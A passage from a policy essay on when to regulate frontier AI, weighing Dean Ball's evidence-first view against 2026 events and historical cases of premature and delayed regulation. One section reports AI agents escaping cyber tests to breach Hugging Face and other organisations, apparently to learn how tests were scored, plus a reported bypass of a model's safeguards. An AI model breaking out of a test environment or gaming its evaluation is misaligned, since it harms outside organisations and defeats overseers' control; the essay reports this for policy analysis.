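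Waiting for evidence can leave too little time to act even without a sudden leap in capabilities. A danger that grows steadily over three years gives no warning if nobody measures it, and too little warning if a rule takes five years to put in place. Sudden advances and weak controls are probably linked, since the competition that produces the advances also tempts companies to skimp on controls.

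Ball's answer to the concern about speed is that a government that can order a company to withdraw a model overnight may not need a rule that takes years to write. The Commerce Department tried this approach in June 2026. It works as long as the company still has the only copies of the model and officials can tell which models are dangerous.

### The federal response in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, changed the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk, as Ball discussed on a Lawfare podcast. On 2 June the president signed an executive order on voluntary testing, which Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written two weeks later. Officials had until July to set up a programme in which developers could submit frontier models for 30 days of testing before release. The order stated that nothing in the section on testing authorised mandatory licensing.

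Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, without waiting for the programme. Amazon then told the government that it had found a way around those safeguards, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

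Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that officials gave only verbal evidence. By the company's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check its account against the government's, because Commerce had published no reasons.

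The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

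| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding; lifted by 30 June |
| 23 July | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House | None unless Congress passes it |
| September | Senate and Federal Trade Commission investigations become public | No new rules |
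| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| 2 December | Still no comprehensive federal AI law | None |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on 4 June. It would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

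Congress had passed neither by the start of December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican partner. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, although several states had passed their own.

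### The agents that left their tests

The most serious evidence of 2026 came from the laboratories. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

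Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, and that the company had paused training its latest models.

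Officials responded less forcefully to these incidents than they had in June. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in early September, Axios reported. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios found that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it was not a response to it. The White House accord of 29 September, which no court can enforce, covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

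Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that intends to assess the causes of serious AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

### How Ball's predictions fared

Ball was right that the government would react. It issued an executive order about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a binding restriction less than two weeks after that. Both came well within his window of 6 to 18 months.

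Ball was less right about what the evidence would lead to. In 2024 he expected a well-founded federal law. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress had bills but no law, though it could still prove him right, since 18 months from the announcement would run to October 2027. The administration was also hostile to general rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and Mondaq noted in September that Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax. Ball had not allowed for a government that would shut down one company's models and still resist rules for the whole industry.

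His confidence that private developers would notice customers misusing their models has held up worst. In July, no customers were involved, and the victim announced the attack before the developer knew its own agents were behind it. But the incidents were break-ins rather than catastrophes. SB 1047 was aimed at damage of around $500 million, so it might not have covered them even if Newsom had signed it.

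Waiting seems to have improved the bill in one respect. Lau and colleagues report that the rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Both changes address risks that became much clearer during 2026. But the version introduced in July still uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which companies it covers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ball expects such thresholds to age poorly, but after two more years of evidence the bill's drafters still had no measure they preferred.

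### Ball's later views

Ball's position had begun to change before 2026. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball said on another Lawfare podcast that making safety plans public was "just a good idea in general for the industry". In 2025 he supported SB 53, California's narrower successor to that bill, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him.

In September 2025, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that democratic governments are meant to react to what people want, and that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people requires far more confidence than betting on it privately. His main worry was that early rules would lock in a bad arrangement. He made exceptions for well-defined technical threats, such as future computers that could break today's encryption, and for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which he expected to help in almost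 any future. He also suggested choosing which companies to regulate by their research and development spending, which they already track for tax purposes.

The June restrictions brought him closer to the people he had argued against. In *Leviathan Waking*, he writes that the country went within weeks from almost no oversight to a regime that most experts found incomprehensibly strict. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds both the companies and the government. He compares this with the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing why it rejects a drug and let the maker appeal, but he does not want such an agency for AI. He thinks elected politicians should settle questions of fairness and acceptable risk, while competing private bodies under public supervision should make technical judgements, such as how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is.

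This change does not mean he was wrong to oppose SB 1047, and he has not said he was, but it weakens one of his 2024 arguments. He had said that the government would act in time because it tends to lash out when threatened. It did lash out in June, and he blamed the lack of a legal framework. A country that waits for evidence without preparing a procedure for using it may end up improvising decisions, which is a drawback of delay even if no catastrophe follows. Ball has since become an interested party. He announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company to build a frontier AI policy team.

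### Who produces the evidence

Ball's argument assumes that evidence of danger will reach the government if the danger is real. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because much of the evidence comes from the companies that a law would regulate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite research finding that most academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

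Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements and train it to stop making them, but subtler associations remain after the training and are harder to detect. One review also found that many standard tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was.

One paper compares today's calls for proof with earlier campaigns. It prints three statements about needing more evidence and invites readers to guess the subject of each. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula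 for inaction and delay".

The tobacco comparison shows that the same words can serve a bad purpose, but it does not prove that they do so here. Tobacco companies disputed harm to people who had already smoked for decades, while opponents of SB 1047 disputed harm that had not yet happened. Casper and colleagues also criticise the leading statement of the evidence-first view because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not refute the article's argument.

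Developers may also be biased towards overstating risks, since they may gain from exaggerating how powerful their models are or from rules that only large companies can afford. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm over Mythos. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that AI companies' requests for new regulation and exemptions from competition law could look like "moat digging", according to Mondaq. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately sent to lawmakers. It would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and it set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

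Casper and colleagues propose passing process rules first. They list 15, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, its testing institute.

Their best argument for making these duties compulsory is that investigating its own risks thoroughly can leave a company worse off than not looking. Lawyers routinely advise firms not to write down safety concerns, because an opponent may later use the document in court. If every developer must document its risks and courts can compare their records, avoiding the investigation no longer gives a company an advantage. The authors expect the burden to be light, since the leading companies have already promised to do much of this. They accept that the information might lead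 to stricter rules later, but think a democracy should be free to act on what it learns.

### Weak evidence and bad rules

The best reply is that a biased or incomplete record is also a poor basis for legislation. Anton Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) uses the EU AI Act as its main example. The Act's drafters first targeted particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became central to the field, the drafters added rules for them late in the process, based partly on a threshold for training compute. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which training thresholds do not measure, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same trouble identifying the most capable models. Rules like these can leave in place barriers that protect nobody, and they use up political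 support that a better law would need.

The June restrictions are a second example, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Commerce withdrew two models from every customer based on one reported flaw. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because none can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

Both examples concern substantive rules or which models to regulate. Casper and colleagues agree that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Leicht supports reporting requirements, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection now, partly because they would help policymakers see where the technology is heading. The two sides therefore mostly agree on process rules.

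### Indicators that lag

A legislature that wants solid evidence before it imposes limits will look for measurable effects, such as lost jobs, faster growth or recorded harm. Leicht calls these lagging indicators because they appear after the capability that causes them. They are a good guide when effects build gradually and there is time to adapt. He fears that AI's effects may stay small for many months and then grow suddenly, after a new technique or even a modest improvement pushes systems past a threshold.

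Suppose an AI system must get all 20 steps of a job right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it finishes the whole job only about 12 percent of the time, and few employers would rely on it. A modest improvement, to 99 percent per step, would let it finish the job about 82 percent of the time. Employment figures collected just before that improvement would show almost no effect from AI.

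Statistics also take time to collect. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, figures that are a year old when published describe systems that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current systems can. If a government starts work on a rule only when those figures appear, the total delay is that year plus the time it takes to prepare the rule and bring it into force.

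Leicht looked for indicators that come earlier and found them unreliable. The obvious one is where companies send their computing power, but the best chips can do almost any kind of AI work, so observers can learn little from a new data centre about what its owner will build. He doubts that anyone tracking chips could have foreseen reasoning models. He concludes that policymakers may not be certain that a new kind of system matters until "it's already too late".

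Tests before release and reports of near misses provide evidence earlier than economic statistics, though both depend on someone noticing what a model has done. A duty to report incidents within days would not have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face attack before 20 July, because the company did not yet know its agents were responsible. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their own agents, including during tests and training, before customers have access.

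## Rules that came too early and how they harden

In the break-even calculation, the risk that an early rule would block a better one was a strong reason to wait, even when the early rule itself imposed little burden. How likely this is depends on lock-in, the process by which a rule, or the absence of one, becomes hard to change. The strength of lock-in has varied widely. American health officials loosened their first rules on gene splicing within three years, while Britain took 31 years to exempt light vehicles from rules written for steam engines.

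### How a rule hardens

Lock-in often begins with a definition. Lawmakers have to say what a rule covers, and they can describe only the technology they know. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, a brief against state AI laws, warns that definitions come out too broad or too narrow because AI is a collection of different methods rather than one product. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give the example of compute thresholds, which were meant to cover only the largest models but will cover many more as computing grows. Even deliberately open wording can rest on old assumptions. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works made with AI.

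Firms then adapt to the rule by hiring compliance staff and redesigning products, and changing the rule would waste some of what they spent. Because much of the cost is fixed, it takes a larger share of revenue at small firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20 percent. The large company may come to favour a rule it once opposed, because the rule keeps rivals out. Auditors and consultants who sell compliance services have an even more obvious interest in keeping it.

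After a rule is adopted, agencies write guidance and train inspectors, judges settle what its disputed words mean, and legislators refer to it in other statutes. Anyone who wants to amend the rule must then deal with everything that depends on it.

It is also hard to assemble the majority needed to amend a rule. In the United States, a bill usually needs a majority in the House, the votes of 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. Firms that benefit from an old rule know that they do, but people who would have started a business without it may never find out what they lost. If a legislature had a 10 percent chance each year of fixing an outdated rule, the fix would take ten years on average, with about a 35 percent chance of taking longer than that. An agency with a 50 percent chance each year would take two years on average.

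Other places may copy the rule in the meantime, or firms may follow it even where it isn't law. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which became a national standard in practice because the state's market was large. The 1975 rule required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small flame. Manufacturers met the test with flame retardants, whose health risks became clear only later. The companies that sold the chemicals lobbied for years to keep the test, and California did not replace it until 2013.

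### Britain's Locomotive Acts

When Parliament passed the first Locomotive Act in 1861, nearly all the powered vehicles on British roads were steam engines, mostly used for farm work. Some weighed 14 tons and were nine feet wide. People reasonably feared that the engines would frighten horses, damage roads and block narrow lanes.

The 1861 Act set speed limits of 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. It also recognised steam vehicles in law and gave them the same tolls as horse-drawn traffic. According to Nicholson's *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (1982), the Act's first effect was to make the number of steam vehicles grow faster.

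In 1865, a second Act imposed the restrictions people remember. It cut the speed limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, according to Motor Sport's *Red flag*, although many people believe it lasted until 1896. Someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead, and the speed limits stayed. The 1878 Act also let counties make their own byelaws, and some counties exceeded their powers. West Sussex required one man with a flag in front of the vehicle and another behind.

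British law put the first cars under a definition written for traction engines. The first car on British roads was a Benz three-wheeler imported in 1888, according to Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*. The courts had held that "locomotive" covered any vehicle not moved by a man's legs or a horse's, so a light car needed the same crew as a 14-ton engine. In October 1895 the engineer John Henry Knight drove a petrol car through Farnham, in Surrey, and the authorities prosecuted him for having no licence and nobody walking in front. The next year Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons, effective 14 November 1896. The new speed limit was 14 miles an hour, soon cut to 12.

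The correction therefore came 31 years after the 1865 Act, but only eight years after the first car appeared on British roads. The shorter period matters more for judging the Acts' effect on the car industry, and accounts of that effect differ a good deal. Kyprianou, writing for the Open University's law school, calls the Acts a "crushing blow" to the early industry. *The growth of motor traffic* claims only that they kept the car from taking root "for a few years".

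Some economic historians doubt that the Acts mattered even that much. Britain had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to develop petrol ones. The home market was smaller than the American one, large engineering firms mostly stayed out, and the people who did build cars cared more about workmanship than volume. Investors also set up the first British car-making group in November 1895, a year before the law changed, although they were lobbying for reform and probably expected it. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. On this evidence, the Acts delayed the car by a few years at most. They may have done more harm to light steam carriages, which nobody had much reason to develop while the law held them to walking pace, but nobody can measure that harm.

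### Utah's Digital Signature Act

In the mid-1990s companies wanted to do business online, but it was unclear whether a court would treat an electronic document as signed. Utah passed the first comprehensive digital signature statute, which the governor signed on 9 March 1995.

The Act was tied to one technical design, public-key infrastructure. A person signs a document with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A certification authority issues certificates vouching that each public key belongs to the named person, and an online database stores them. Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities*, a law review comment published the year after the Act passed, described the Act as complex and ambitious and criticised how it divided liability.

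By April 1996, half a dozen other governments and several large companies had contacted Utah about the Act, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*. Numerous states and several foreign countries later passed similar laws, though FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* expresses doubt that their lawmakers had thought carefully about the consequences. The Act also helped create an industry. BizWest (2000) describes Digital Signature Trust, a company founded in 1996, after the Act passed, to serve as a trusted third party for digital signatures.

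The market developed differently. In 2000 Congress passed a law that recognised almost any electronic signature. A representative of Digital Signature Trust told BizWest that even pressing nine on a telephone would count. Utah adopted a model state law with the same neutral approach that year, but kept the old Act alongside it. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) relaxed the old Act slightly by allowing a state agency to act as a certification authority instead of requiring it to.

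Utah repealed the Act in March 2006, 11 years after passing it. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the neutral laws of 2000 and the technology's failure to catch on in the state. By then the Act had spread through the state's code, so the repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, struck out 29 sections and had to amend 12 others, including provisions on notaries, limited liability companies and licences to handle controlled drugs.

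The Act seems to have done little damage, because it gave people one way to sign documents and didn't require them to use it. Once the law recognised simpler methods, people could ignore the Act. A compulsory rule with the same flaw would have done much more damage.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law, required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a limit on copying. Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

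### Nuclear power licensing

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before the United States had a commercial reactor. Under the Act, a company needed one licence to build a plant and a second to run it. Two steps made sense while designs were experimental, because a company could start building from a preliminary design and settle the details later. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission added general design criteria, which it wrote for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved.

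Reactors quickly became much larger, and regulators kept finding new hazards. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 both led to new requirements. Companies building plants had to redo finished work, and even a finished plant might not get its second licence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service. Local and state officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan, and by the time regulators granted a full licence in 1989, the owner had agreed with the state to close it.

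The licensing system was slow to change even after its faults were well known. In 1978 the Carter administration asked Congress to let regulators approve sites and standard designs in advance, but Congress did not pass the bill. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, created a single licence for building and operating a plant, and Congress confirmed the change in 1992. The assumption that reactors would be cooled by water lasted longer. In 2019 Congress told the commission to write rules suited to any type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027.

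Researchers disagree about how much of the rising cost of American reactors was due to regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed constantly tightening rules for quadrupling the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings, and that labour productivity at recent plants was far below what the industry expected.

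These findings conflict less than they seem to. A company may need more supervisors partly because regulators demand more records, so regulation causes some of the soft costs. But a better licensing process did not make reactors cheap. The first project built under the single licence, at Vogtle in Georgia, started its first new reactor in 2023, about seven years late, and cost more than twice its original budget.

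The dispute matters for AI because writers often use nuclear power as the main warning against early regulation. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably led to disastrous missed opportunities, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear power would have saved. That figure depends on how much cheaper nuclear power would have been without the rules, which is the point in dispute. Nuclear power is also an imperfect example of premature regulation. The two-step licence did come early, but many of the expensive requirements followed accidents and years of operating experience, so they are better evidence of how rules accumulate than of what happens when a government acts without evidence.

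### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 American biologists showed that they could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether this was dangerous. The bacterium they used, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would use DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk.

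The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned six kinds of experiment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them, while private companies complied voluntarily. The guidelines called for a review at least once a year.

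The precautions made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to take an experiment with the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the rules required the highest level of containment. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, then a small start-up, avoided the need for such containment by making the gene chemically, and produced human insulin in bacteria that year.

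Evidence about the danger arrived quickly, partly because the NIH paid for it. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, 30 months after issuing them, and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or no prior approval.

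### What made some rules correctable

| Rule | Who could change it | What it specified | Regular review of the evidence | Time to major correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Acts | Parliament | Speeds and crew for any powered road vehicle | No | 13 years to drop the flag; 31 to exempt light vehicles |
| Utah's Digital Signature Act | State legislature | One signature technology | No | 5 years to accept alternatives; 11 to repeal |
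| Nuclear licensing | Regulator, and Congress for the basic structure | Two licences; criteria for water-cooled plants | Case by case | 35 years to a single licence |
| DNA guidelines | NIH | Containment for each type of experiment | At least yearly | 2.5 years |

Some of the longer times overstate how hard the rules were to correct, because they include years before anything had changed to make a correction necessary. Parliament corrected its rule eight years after the first car appeared on British roads. Utah took six years from the neutral laws of 2000, and American nuclear licensing took 11 from the Carter administration's request. The NIH was still by far the fastest, at 18 months from the Falmouth meeting, though the gap is smaller.

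The power to amend seems to have mattered most. The NIH could rewrite its guidelines after taking advice and public comments, without a vote in Congress. Parliament and Utah's legislature had to find time to pass a bill, and each did so only after an industry or a rival law had made the old law look absurd.

An agency with the power to change a rule may not use it. American nuclear regulators had wide powers and still took more than a decade to simplify licensing. The public blames a regulator for an accident far more readily than for a plant that nobody built, so officials have much more reason to add requirements than to remove them. The NIH, by contrast, was under pressure to loosen its rules, because it funded the research it was restricting and its scientists wanted to get on with their work.

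Specific wording did less harm than critics of early rules might expect. The DNA guidelines were the most detailed of the four, with containment levels for long lists of experiments, and the NIH corrected them soonest. The Locomotive Acts used a broad definition, which is why they applied to cars. Specific wording affects how soon a rule goes out of date and whom it covers by mistake, but the power to amend the rule affects how long the mistake lasts.

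A scheduled review helped the NIH because it came with new evidence and an expert committee to weigh it. Without these, it would probably have changed little. Laws can require such reviews, or make rules expire unless legislators renew them, but both approaches need people with the time and knowledge to use them.

Four cases are too few to show how often early rules harden. Writers remember the Locomotive Acts and Utah's Act because they went wrong, and seldom write about early rules that worked or that officials quietly fixed. Dickinson and Frazier claim that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their examples of rash laws do not establish this, because the examples leave out the harm from laws that came too late. A lack of rules can also become entrenched.

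### Ball's lock-in argument

Ball gave the most developed version of the lock-in argument about AI in his interview with 80,000 Hours. "Regulation invites path dependency", he said, and he feared that early rules would bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent.

Ball's example is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can copy and modify. He worries that a few AI companies could become so rich that they upset the balance of power in society, and he imagines OpenAI being worth $50 trillion. That danger would shrink if many people could build and run advanced models. A safety rule that made open models too risky or expensive to release might therefore prevent some misuse but leave power more concentrated. Ball admits that he might be wrong and that open models might be "terrible". He thinks nobody yet knows enough about the economics of AI to say whether its developers will end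 up like utilities or like Standard Oil, which once dominated American oil.

Ball makes a similar point about continual learning, an AI system's ability to pick up new skills while in use. Developers might give a model a much larger working memory, in which case existing ways of governing models would still mostly fit. Or they might build models that keep changing their own internal settings as they learn, which would make a safety test before release a much weaker guide to what the model could do six months later. A law written now would have to assume one or the other. He also expects advanced AI to change government itself, and sees little sense in extending ageing institutions to govern it before anyone knows what new ones are possible.

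Wiblin sums up the danger as addressing the wrong problem, with the wrong tools, through the wrong institutions. He also put the opposite case to Ball. A government that acts a little early can watch how a rule works and improve it each year, as a technology company does with a product, but one that waits for the technology to stop changing may wait forever. When Wiblin set out the case for waiting, however, he noted that governments tend to pass rules and then neglect them. Three of the four historical cases support that point.

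The DNA guidelines are the exception, and a serious problem for a general version of Ball's argument. By his standards this was a poor time to act, since the danger was speculative, the technology was about three years old, and the rules included outright bans. Yet the first restrictions did not lock genetic engineering into bad rules. The biotechnology industry developed while the restrictions were in force, and in 1982 US regulators approved insulin made by bacteria.

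Ball could reply that he allows for "small things now" and objects only to big, ambitious steps. Guidelines that one funding agency could rewrite are arguably small. But if so, the size of a step depends on how easy it is to reverse as well as how much it restricts. A government could then take fairly strict steps early if it kept them easy to revise.

Ball has a better reply, which is that the DNA rules were easier to loosen than a rule against open-source AI would be. Almost everyone the DNA rules restricted wanted them loosened, nobody made money from keeping them, and a few experiments could show that the feared danger was small. Ball's open-source example differs on each count. A rule that kept open models off the market would benefit the largest developers, who could afford to lobby for it. A test showing that one open model is harmless would be little evidence about the next one, so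 testing would never settle the matter as it largely did for laboratory *E. coli*.

Congress also came close to replacing the guidelines with a law. Members introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and one of the main ones, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists used the new evidence to lobby against the bills, and none passed. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into law, the NIH could not have relaxed them on its own in 1978.

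Europe did put its rules on genetic engineering into law, in directives of 1990 and 2001 on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. Newer methods can make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes, including some that could have occurred naturally. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered in this way still fell under the 2001 directive, and the European Commission did not propose easing the rules for them until 2023. The delay was partly a political choice, because many Europeans wanted strict rules on modified crops, but the directive's definition had also hardened in the way Ball describes.

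The NIH quickly changed how strict the American guidelines were, but still applied them according to the technique a scientist used. The guidelines did not fully cover DNA made by chemical synthesis until 2013, and they still do not cover a dangerous virus altered by older methods, such as passing it repeatedly through animals. To keep an AI rule correctable, a legislature therefore has to let officials revise both what the rule covers and how strict it is.

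## Rules that came too late and what delay cost

Having no rule can also become hard to change, and people may be harmed in the meantime. This happened in the United States with steamboat boilers, medicines, leaded petrol and privately traded financial contracts. An effective rule took between 5 and 64 years to arrive after the first serious warning. The harm in those years is an upper limit on the harm caused by delay, because an earlier rule would not have prevented all of it.

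### Steamboat boilers

In 1817, after several boiler explosions on steamboats, the city of Philadelphia asked a panel of engineers what to do. They recommended regular pressure tests and a safety valve in a locked box to stop crews from tampering with it. The city passed the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. These laws achieved little because each applied only to travel within one state.

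Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why it failed. Inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit, and the law set no standard for boilers. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because owners often had no money to pay.

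The U.S. Congress passed a stronger act on 30 August 1852. It created a federal inspection service, required a yearly test in which inspectors pumped water into each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, and made engineers and pilots get licences. It also required a locked safety valve, 35 years after Philadelphia's engineers had proposed one.

Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed 1,557 people on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) between 1839 and 1852. About 0.10 people died for every million miles that passengers and crew travelled in the eight years before the act took effect, and about 0.03 in the eight years after.

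The act does not deserve all the credit. Langlois and colleagues found that travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders improved boilers and crews learned to run them. John Burke's 1966 history, the standard account, instead describes an unregulated industry that failed until the government stepped in. Projections by Langlois and colleagues imply that about 131 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued. Only 47 occurred, so the act seems to have prevented nearly two-thirds of the projected explosions. Its advantage over the trend shrank from about fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860.

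If an equally good law in 1838 had cut deaths by the same proportion, it would have saved about 1,000 of the 1,557 people. That estimate is probably too high, because a pump that kept water in the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened, came into wide use only shortly before 1852. Also, few people on the rivers understood why boilers burst. The government had paid for careful experiments between 1831 and 1836, but only 500 separate copies of the main report were printed. A later report summarising the results had a printing of 10,000 in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the rules did.

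### Medicines and thalidomide

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited mislabelled and adulterated medicines but let companies sell new drugs without testing them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began pressing for a stronger law in 1933, but the bill stalled in Congress. In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company had not checked whether the product was safe. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

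Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

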